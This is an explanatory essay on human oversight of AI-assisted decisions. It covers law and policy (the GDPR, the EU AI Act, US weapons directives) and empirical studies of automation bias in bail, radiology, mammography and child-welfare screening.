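Supporters of the argument can reply that someone who signs in a hurry hasn't made a decision, and that the remedy is to specify the work the person must do. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin suggests giving people tasks that deliberately slow them down. A judge might write down her reasoning before seeing an offender's risk score, then explain any difference between the two. This should make it harder to copy the score, but an organisation that bought the software to save time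 has an incentive to drop the task.

### Blame without control

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the control room indicator showed only that the system had sent it a signal to close. Much of the early blame fell on the operators, who had believed the valve was shut.

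Htin applies the idea to the Tempe crash. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The NTSB had blamed Uber as well as her, but the company reached a civil settlement with Elaine Herzberg's family and faced no criminal charge.

Htin also describes a trap for social workers who use software to assess risks to children. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the software and a child is hurt, and for enforcing its bias if they follow it and it discriminates.

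A legislature can answer this objection by changing who is liable. Htin would hold an organisation negligent if it puts a person in charge of a high-risk system without designing the job around what people can do and training them for the system's failures. A developer whose system causes unexplained harm would be presumed negligent unless it could show that it had followed a recognised safety standard. Someone would still have to answer for the decision, but more of the burden would fall on those who can prevent the harm. However, a company could meet the standard on paper and leave the operator's job unchanged.

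### Cover for a bad system

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some let officials depart from its advice, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all of them assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that the evidence suggests otherwise. People defer to bad advice, and when they override a system, they often make the outcome worse.

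He also argues that these policies can do harm even when the reviewer does not. An agency that wants to use a questionable algorithm can point to the official who makes the final decision, so the oversight requirement makes the algorithm easier to adopt. When the algorithm fails, the agency and the vendor can blame that official.

The Wisconsin case *State v. Loomis* (2016) fits this account. Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence because the judge had seen a risk score from a commercial program whose workings were secret. The state's supreme court allowed courts to keep using such scores, partly because a judge could disagree with them. It barred judges from letting the score determine the sentence and required written warnings about its limits, but it didn't open the program to inspection.

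Green sees value in human discretion and doesn't conclude that software should decide alone. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and obtain public approval before adopting the algorithm. This shifts the burden of proof to the agency, which seems right for a tool that affects people who can't choose a different agency. It is harder to establish how often agencies adopt a bad system because a human will review its decisions. Some would have adopted it anyway, and in those cases even a weak reviewer might prevent a few errors.

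### Inconsistent human decisions

Defenders of automation point out that people treat similar cases very differently. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) compared American immigration judges and found that in Miami, a Colombian asylum seeker had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another in the same building. Differences in the judges' caseloads could hardly explain so large a gap, and for many applicants, which judge they got mattered more than the facts of their case.

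One reply is that consistency can be worse than variation if the consistent answer is wrong. Robodebt made the same mistake for hundreds of thousands of people. A harsh judge, by contrast, affects only her own cases, and her colleagues' different decisions are evidence that something is wrong. This is a good argument against relying on a single untested system, but it doesn't help people whose cases go to the harsh judge.

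Giving every judge the same AI advice would make their decisions vary less, but only to the extent that they follow it. The more closely they follow it, the less their own judgment contributes. An organisation can partly avoid this trade-off by using software to find decisions that differ sharply from those in similar cases and having a second person review them.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

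The best-known legal form of this argument is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the exception rests on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

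An organization could try to get around the word "solely" by having an employee click "confirm" on every automated refusal. Guidance from Europe's data protection authorities therefore says the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed another gap in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. When she asked how the score had been reached, SCHUFA gave her only general information, arguing that it supplied a number and the bank made the decision. The court held that the score is the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost every case. If SCHUFA's argument had succeeded, the duty to explain would have fallen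 only on the bank, which didn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

The bank can keep its decision outside Article 22 if an employee truly reassesses the application, for example by considering income the agency didn't know about. The judgment doesn't define how heavily a lender must rely on the score to draw on it "strongly". A lender that follows the score in 99% of cases is presumably covered by Article 22, but it's less clear whether one that follows it in 70% is.

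In a later case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria (2025), the court held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how a system used their data to reach its result. Handing over a complex formula doesn't meet this requirement, though showing how different data would have changed the result may. The duty to give reasons can therefore apply to the automated process itself.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

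Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, which include software for assessing creditworthiness and selecting job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

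Gaube and colleagues describe the purpose of Article 14 as reducing the risks that technical safeguards can't eliminate, which is a competence reason. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. The main exception is for systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces, where two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some police and border uses are exempt from this requirement.

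None of these duties apply yet. Most were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until December 2027, a rejected borrower in the EU has to rely mainly on the GDPR.

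### California's rule on insurance denials

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers' decisions about whether care is medically necessary. AI may help process a request, but only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the relevant clinical issues, may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

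The law restricts automated refusals but lets insurers automate approvals. This fits the earlier arithmetic and has people review the decisions where a mistake hurts patients most, although approving useless or risky treatment can also harm them.

The law specifies what the clinician must consider but sets no minimum time. A regulator could still use the time spent as evidence, because nobody can consider a medical history in 1.2 seconds. Many US employers pay for their workers' care directly instead of buying insurance, and state insurance law largely doesn't apply to those health plans.

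### Human judgment over the use of force

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is looser than "a human in the loop", the phrase often used to summarise the American military's standard. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

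The required judgment can therefore come before the weapon selects a target. A ship's captain who switches on a gun that shoots down incoming missiles decides when, where and against what kind of threat to use it. No one approves each shot, because there would be no time. People who authorise or operate these weapons must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field.

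In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the 2023 directive within 90 days and a review every year. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* puts the deadline in early September and points out that the 2023 directive doesn't cover specific testing procedures for AI. In mid-August the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the official list of directives under the department's newer name, still showed the 2023 version. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls for systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable" and for clear lines of accountability, but these requirements leave open how much a person must decide.

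The US military's doctrine on choosing targets already envisages AI doing more than informing people. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June, describes a revision approved in April without public disclosure. The revision contrasts current practice, in which a human initiates actions, with future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress may require completely autonomous systems, though it also notes serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. Both accounts can be true, because the official was describing current practice rather than the future systems in the doctrine.

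Having officers monitor strikes instead of initiating them would matter a great deal, because they would no longer have to form a view of the target first. They would have to notice a mistake and stop it in time, which people supervising automated cars do badly. An officer would probably still be legally responsible, so she could become a moral crumple zone, with far more lives at stake than in a car. Supporters of autonomy reply that a slower force may lose, and that some defensive weapons already work too fast for individual approval. That reply is strong for a gun aimed at incoming missiles but much weaker for a planned strike on a building. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that a growing number of states and organisations want international regulation or a ban on ethical grounds, and better target recognition alone wouldn't remove those objections.

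### Eye screening without a doctor

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, the first device to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image. It checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary doctor's surgery photograph both of the patient's eyes. If the software detects more than mild retinopathy, it refers the patient to an eye specialist. Otherwise, it recommends another screening in 12 months. If the pictures are too poor to analyse, staff retake them, and if that fails, the patient should see a specialist.

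The FDA based its decision on a trial with 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The device correctly identified 87.4% of the patients with more than mild retinopathy and 89.5% of those without it. Suppose 1,000 people take the test and 100 of them have more than mild retinopathy. The device refers about 182 people, 87 of whom have it. It sends the other 818 home, including 13 who have it and whose images no doctor reviews.

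Several features make this easier to accept than an automated refusal of treatment. The question is narrow, and researchers can check the answers against expert readings of more detailed images. A person examines patients who test positive, so a false alarm means an extra visit, not an operation. The disease usually progresses slowly enough for the next year's screening to catch some of the missed cases. The authorisation also excludes many cases in which extra facts would matter, such as patients who already have blurred vision or have had laser treatment on the retina. These exclusions are fixed rules for handing cases to people, and they depend on staff asking the right questions before taking the pictures.

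The alternative to the automated test was often no eye examination. The FDA said that about half of people with diabetes don't see an eye doctor every year. In a randomised trial of 164 young people with diabetes (Wolf and colleagues, 2024), everyone offered the automated test at their diabetes clinic completed it within six months, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye specialist. The trial measured attendance rather than sight, but a test can only help prevent blindness in people who take it. Requiring a specialist to read every image might have caught a few more cases among those screened, while making the test slower and more expensive to offer.

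The manufacturer says it accepts liability for the device's performance and carries malpractice insurance, so a patient can hold someone responsible even though no doctor made the decision. She can also ask for an ordinary eye examination if she doubts the result. But a patient with a false negative has little reason to doubt it, and the device isn't designed to find other diseases, such as glaucoma, that a specialist might notice during an examination.

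## How well people decide with AI advice

People usually decide better with an AI adviser than without one, but often worse than the AI would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together.

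The experiments used different measures, such as accuracy, error and quality. To compare them, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result into a standard unit called Hedges' $g$, which is roughly

$$g = \frac{\text{pair's average score} - \text{comparison's average score}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}.$$

Pairs of a person and an AI system did better on average than people working alone, with an effect size of $g = +0.64$. If scores follow a bell curve, the average pair would beat about 74% of unaided people. But pairs did worse on average than the better of the person and the system ($g = -0.23$), so on the outcomes these experiments measured, letting the stronger of the two work alone would have been better on average. This comparison is a little harsh on the pairs, because an organisation may not know beforehand which one is stronger.

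People and the system together did better than either alone when people were better at the task ($g = +0.46$), but much worse than the system alone when the system was better ($g = -0.54$). On decisions with a fixed set of options, pairs did worse than the better of the two alone ($-0.27$). They seemed to do better than either alone on creative tasks such as writing ($+0.19$), but only 34 results concerned these tasks, and the gain could be due to chance.

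Most of those experiments used systems that are now outdated. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *AutoAnalysis*, an update from October 2026, covers only generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. It draws on 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Pairs again did better than people alone ($+0.53$) and worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better ($-0.35$), although only 171 results allowed the second comparison. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so the data may contain errors. The analysis also leaves out work that hasn't passed peer review, so the newest models are probably under-represented.

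### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

One set of experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis shows how a pair can beat the person and still lose to the system. The researchers used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI advice for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
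| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People who judged the hotel reviews improved by 14 points because they followed much of the advice. They would have improved by 18 points if they had followed all of it. To end up below the system, they must have rejected right advice more often than they corrected wrong advice. The published averages don't reveal how often each happened, but the invented counts below would produce the same total for 100 reviews:

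| | Person accepts the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right (73) | 61 right decisions | 12 wrong decisions |
| Advice is wrong (27) | 19 wrong decisions | 8 right decisions |

Automation bias caused the 19 wrong decisions in the bottom row, and under-reliance, or rejecting correct advice, caused the 12 in the top row. A pair's overall accuracy doesn't distinguish between these failures. If people had rejected 20 right answers and 16 wrong ones, they would still have scored 69%. An organisation needs both counts because a remedy for one failure can worsen the other. For example, warning people that the system makes mistakes might reduce automation bias but increase under-reliance.

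With the birds, people using the system scored 17 points more than the system alone, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the 27 mistakes it made in every 100 pictures. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust advice about it. This fits the hotel reviews, where people on their own did little better than chance and so had little basis for deciding which advice to reject.

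### Radiologists with an AI system's predictions

Professionals with years of training can also fail to benefit from good advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, first circulated in 2023, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with an AI system's probabilities for various diseases, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The system, trained on about 250,000 X-rays, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but it dates from 2019, so this result doesn't show how accurate current systems are.

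The clinical history improved the radiologists' diagnoses on average, but the AI predictions did not, even though the radiologists moved their estimates towards those predictions. The predictions improved diagnoses when the system was very confident and made them worse when it was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure of their own reading, but worsened the diagnoses of those who were confident.

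Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the system's predictions too little weight compared with their own information. They also treated its predictions as independent evidence, although they and the system had looked at the same X-ray.

People can become overconfident if they treat AI advice as independent evidence when it isn't. Suppose one in ten patients has a disease, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a faint shadow that is six times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it. The odds rise to 6 to 9, or 40%. An AI system responds to the same shadow and also reports 40%. If she treats this as new evidence, she multiplies the odds by six again and gets 36 to 9, or 80%. But if the system detected nothing she had missed, the right figure is still 40%.

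Agarwal and colleagues show that a radiologist whose only mistake was giving the AI system's advice too little weight would still do better with the advice than without it. But counting the same evidence twice can make her do worse than she would without the advice. They conclude that most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI advice or to the system alone. They also estimate that a radiologist with AI advice would be the best choice for many more patients if radiologists combined the information correctly.

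The study has some limits. Most chest diseases have no definitive test, so "accurate" here means close to the combined opinion of five experienced specialists. The radiologists also assessed old cases with an unfamiliar tool, and might have learned its weaknesses after a year of use.

### Judges who override a risk score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found a similar result on a larger scale in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of real bail decisions by judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The city's software predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, and recommends release or detention. Judges often override it, both for defendants it rates as low risk and for those it rates as high risk.

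A judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct, even if she is good at choosing whom to release. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge's results with those the software would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate this from the records of more lenient judges, who released more defendants with similar scores.

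On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. When they overrode the software, 90% of the judges did worse than it and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

These successful judges overrode the software about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants whose records looked similar. They seem to have differed in how they used information the software didn't have. In a survey, the successful judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less successful judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also reacted more strongly to irrelevant events. They became more likely to detain people whose records suggested low risk after a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while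 on release.

Judges in this court therefore did know things the data left out, but only one in ten used that knowledge well enough to beat the software. If the court could reliably identify those judges, letting only them override the software would probably reduce misconduct, but the policy would be hard to defend to a defendant whose judge wasn't allowed to override.

Accuracy was a fair test here because the law lets bail judges consider only the risk of misconduct. Sentencing judges also have to weigh punishment and mercy, so accuracy would not be a fair test of their decisions.

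Judges may also follow advice for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases and not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright argues that a judge faces milder consequences for a mistake when she can point to a recommendation that supported her decision. If so, some judges accept advice because it protects them from blame, and making judges answerable for each decision could increase automation bias.

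### Doctors with advice from language models

Doctors have also missed much of the benefit that AI advice could offer. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly gave half of 50 American doctors access to GPT-4 while they worked through written cases. Those with access scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the doctors had no training in using it.

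A more structured method gave better results a year later. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 clinicians to see an AI system's opinion either before or after forming their own. The system then summarized where the two opinions agreed and differed. Clinicians scored 85% if they saw its opinion first and 82% if they gave their own first, compared with 75% when they used conventional resources. The system alone scored 90%, but the difference between its score and those of the clinicians working with it could be due to chance.

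These trials mostly tested good advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested bad advice in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training. The doctors assessed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, which they were free to ignore. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

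Doctors with error-free advice scored about 85%, and those whose advice contained the planted errors scored about 73%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. This difference is averaged over all six cases, but both groups received good advice in three of them. If the errors did not lower scores in those three cases, they lowered scores in the other three by about 28 points.

The result is about how doctors respond when the model is wrong, and the researchers chose the errors themselves, so a language model that makes fewer mistakes wouldn't change the result much. But the trial was small and used written cases, and real advice is unlikely to be wrong half the time. Doctors who rarely saw errors might be even less watchful.

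Experience offers some protection against wrong AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast X-rays with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggested rating was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were correct about 20% of the time and very experienced ones about 45%, although only five radiologists were in the very experienced group.

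### Whether explanations and confidence scores help

An explanation can make bad advice more persuasive, even though it should help people spot advice that rests on a mistake. Bansal, Wu and colleagues found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's advice, whether it was right or wrong. That reduces under-reliance but increases automation bias.

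The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant overall effect of explanations, but in the 2026 update, people gained more from AI when it explained its advice. One possible reason is that explanations lead people to accept more advice, which helps when the advice is usually right. However, the update compared separate experiments, and those with explanations may have differed in other ways.

Showing people the AI's confidence has also helped less than designers hoped. The 2024 analysis found that it made no significant difference. Nalisnick and colleagues describe two user studies in which better calibration did not lead to better decisions. In one, people benefited from confidence scores whether or not the scores were well calibrated. In the other, they tended to do better when the scores were skewed.

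Calibration may not help, because the person has information that the score doesn't take into account. Suppose a system gives 200 diagnoses at 70% confidence and 140 of them are right, so it is perfectly calibrated. A doctor then examines the patients. The system is right in 95 of the 100 cases where her examination supports its diagnosis, and in 45 of the 100 where it doesn't. A score of 70% is therefore too low for the first group and too high for the second. Nalisnick and colleagues point to theoretical work on a possible solution, which is to calibrate the system's confidence separately for different levels of the person's own confidence. That requires the person to report how confident she is before the system advises her.

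### Whether deciding first and training help

People who decide before they see the advice have a view of their own to compare it with. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and similar ways of making people think harder in an experiment with 199 participants. People using these designs accepted wrong advice less often than people who simply received advice with an explanation. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced automation bias most, so a company that chose software by user satisfaction would probably reject those designs.

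The trial by Everett and colleagues found no clear benefit from deciding before seeing the AI's advice. Clinicians scored 82% when they decided first and 85% when they saw the advice first. The system was right in most cases, though, so the clinicians had little bad advice to resist. Deciding first would probably matter more with a weaker system, or with an unfamiliar case on which a strong system fails.

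The evidence on training is thin. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still followed many of the planted errors, but the trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested a more specific kind of training, which lets people experience the system's failures, with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process. Those who had seen the system fail in training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though not always thoroughly enough. Only telling people that a system can be wrong may do less, since the test-track drivers who hit the obstacle had also heard about their car's limits.

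### Giving each case to the person or the system

If people combine their own judgment with AI advice badly, an organisation can instead let the system decide the cases it handles better and give the rest to people without advice. In the 2026 meta-analysis, pairs that divided the work, for instance by handling different parts of a task, did better against both comparisons. Evidence on this used to be sparse, as only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis had tested a division fixed in advance.

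CoDoC, a tool from Google DeepMind and its partners, applies the learned deferral described earlier to medical images. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues introduced it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (2023). For each past case, it needs the AI system's score, the clinician's opinion and the correct diagnosis. It uses these to learn the range of scores in which clinicians are more reliable than the system. It doesn't use the image itself, so a hospital could add CoDoC to software it has already bought.

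Suppose past cases show the system is better than radiologists when its cancer score is below 0.2 or above 0.9, and worse in between. CoDoC would then accept the system's answer for a new scan scored 0.05 and send a scan scored 0.6 to a radiologist.

On past British breast scans, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% compared with the usual two readers, without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. In tests on tuberculosis, it reduced false positives for three of five commercial AI systems. These results are promising, but the AI systems are several years old and the researchers tested CoDoC on old cases. No patient's care depended on it, so the results don't show how radiologists would behave if they knew every scan they received was difficult.

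### The MASAI trial

MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's breast screening programme, tested a more cautious division of labour on real patients. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe how it worked. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists breast screening and colonoscopy as the areas with the strongest evidence of benefit.

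Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or screening with AI. In standard screening, two radiologists read each scan. In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total. Two radiologists also read any scan the software failed to score. Radiologists therefore still read every scan and decided which women to recall for further tests.

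The radiologists could see the risk score from the start. It was meant to make them more suspicious of high-risk scans and slower to recall women with low-risk ones. For scans that scored 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas, but it hid the marks until the radiologist chose to reveal them. Radiologists had instructions to do this only at the end of the reading, which is a mild form of deciding before seeing the AI's advice.

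Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, reported the final results in January 2026. The table combines them with the earlier ones:

| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
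| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers than those in the other group, with almost no increase in false alarms. An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of the last one. The interval cancer rates in the table correspond to about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other.

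The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, and its goal was to show that AI did not increase them by more than 20%. The best estimate was a 12% reduction, with a plausible range from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial therefore met its goal but did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

The improvement in sensitivity came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, or $338/(338+82)$ in the AI group. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer turned up later as interval cancers. Random assignment should have given the groups similar numbers of cancers at the start. Apart from chance, the likely explanation is that most of the other 65 would have been found at a later screening or would never have caused harm.

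Finding a cancer one screening earlier can still matter a great deal. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes. The AI group did not have more low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, the kind that most often leads to needless treatment. However, low-grade invasive cancers rose from 67 to 100. The results so far don't show whether fewer women will die.

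The software flagged 655 scans as extra-high risk. Radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. Hernström and colleagues take this as evidence that radiologists should make the final decision, and recalling all 655 women would certainly have caused many more false alarms. But the recall rate doesn't show whether any of the women they didn't recall had cancer.

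MASAI compared the whole package with standard screening, so it can't separate the effect of sorting the scans from that of the scores or the marks. It also had no group in which the software decided alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that another prospective trial, ScreenTrustCAD, did test that option. Compared with two radiologists, one radiologist with AI detected 4% more cancers, and AI alone detected 2% fewer. Both results met the trial's standard for being no worse than two radiologists.

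Other programmes may not get MASAI's results. The trial used one brand of scanner and one AI product in a part of Sweden where radiologists recall few women, and most of its 16 radiologists were very experienced. Programmes that already use one reader per scan, such as South Korea's, also can't save work by dropping a second reading. In South Korea, the AI-STREAM study found 5.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it.

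## Whether people do better when the situation is new

Most handoffs rest on the assumption that a person will cope with a case the system can't handle. The classic argument for this assumption is Meehl's example of the broken leg, from a 1954 book that compared experts' predictions with those of statistical formulas. Suppose a formula uses a professor's age and habits to predict, with 90% probability, that he will go to the cinema tonight. An observer who knows he broke his leg this morning is right to ignore the formula. The formula doesn't account for broken legs, because too few people in the past records had one.

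The psychologist Gordon Allport argued that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending. That is true if someone knows another relevant fact about him, but otherwise 80% is the best estimate available.

Meehl didn't think the broken-leg example justified trusting experts in general. About 20 studies had compared formulas with experts by then, and the formulas had done at least as well in every one. He warned that experts who are free to overrule a formula find far too many such exceptions.

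Suppose the formula predicts a cinema visit on each of 1,000 evenings and is wrong on 100 of them, including ten when the professor has a broken leg. An observer who overrules the formula only on those ten evenings cuts the errors to 90. A second observer also overrules it on 40 evenings when the professor looks tired and his chance of going is 75% instead of the usual 90%. He still goes on 30 of those 40 evenings, so she corrects ten more errors but adds 30 new ones. Her total is 110 errors, ten more than the formula makes alone.

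Tiredness is evidence, and she was right to notice it. But a fact justifies the opposite prediction only if it pushes the chance below 50%, and few facts do that as reliably as a broken leg. Most of the bail judges did worse than their software when they overrode it, which fits Meehl's warning.

A system with an ordinary confidence threshold also wouldn't have handed Meehl's case to a person, because the formula gave its prediction a 90% probability. Only someone already looking at the professor would have noticed the broken leg.

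### Call screeners with faulty scores

A child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides evidence that people can notice such exceptions in real work. Workers there decide whether to investigate each report of possible abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them software that scored the risk to the children from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk that a child would have to leave home was 18 or more, the software marked the call for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

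A technical fault then made some scores wrong. Database queries returned zeros instead of facts about the family, so a family with a long history of welfare cases could look as if it had none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores that workers saw with the scores the software should have shown.

Workers investigated 66% of all calls the software marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those it marked by mistake. They responded more strongly when a score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest.

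Here, a "wrong" score is one that differs from what the software would have calculated with correct data, and the corrected score may also be inaccurate for a family. But the investigation results support the workers' judgment. Among investigated calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county accepted for services more than half of the families whose scores were underestimated, compared with 15% of the others.

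The workers may not have realised that any particular score was wrong. Someone who read the family's records and gave the score little weight would have made much the same choices. But they did take some account of the software. After it was introduced, they investigated 71% of the calls that belonged in the mandatory group, up from 58% of comparable calls before.

The workers also had advantages that many people who receive handoffs lack. They could still see the correct records in the county's database, and they had learned to judge calls before the software existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start the job with the software would do as well. Although the data were faulty, the calls were also of a kind the workers handled every day.

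### Experiments with unfamiliar examples

Researchers can study unfamiliar cases more directly by leaving some kinds of case out of a system's training. In most experiments on people and AI, they instead divide one collection of cases at random, train the system on one part and test it on another. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, argue that this favours the system, because the test cases resemble its training data.

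The researchers built simple models for three tasks. One model predicted whether American defendants would break the terms of their release before trial, and another predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years. Both learned only from defendants older than about 25. The third identified a person's profession from an online biography, and learned only from biographies of at least 281 characters.

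For each task, 1,296 people recruited online judged ten cases of the kind the model had learned from and ten of the kind left out. One group in six worked without any help from the model. The table compares that group's accuracy with the model's:

| Task | People, familiar cases | Model, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | Model, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking release terms | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
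| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Identifying a profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

"Familiar" here means familiar to the model. On the first two tasks, where guessing would score 50%, people were almost as accurate as the model on younger defendants, but only because the model's accuracy fell more than theirs. On the release-terms task, the model's accuracy fell by 13.4 points and people's by 5.0. People did better on short biographies than on long ones, but the model was still 8.2 points more accurate than they were.

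The other five groups got explanations of the model's predictions in training, and some also got them while judging the test cases. On unfamiliar biographies, all of these groups did worse than the model alone. On younger defendants, some did slightly better than the model, but the differences could be due to chance. However, Liu and colleagues found that people followed the model's wrong predictions less often for younger defendants than for older ones. This suggests that people can partly recognise when a learned pattern doesn't fit.

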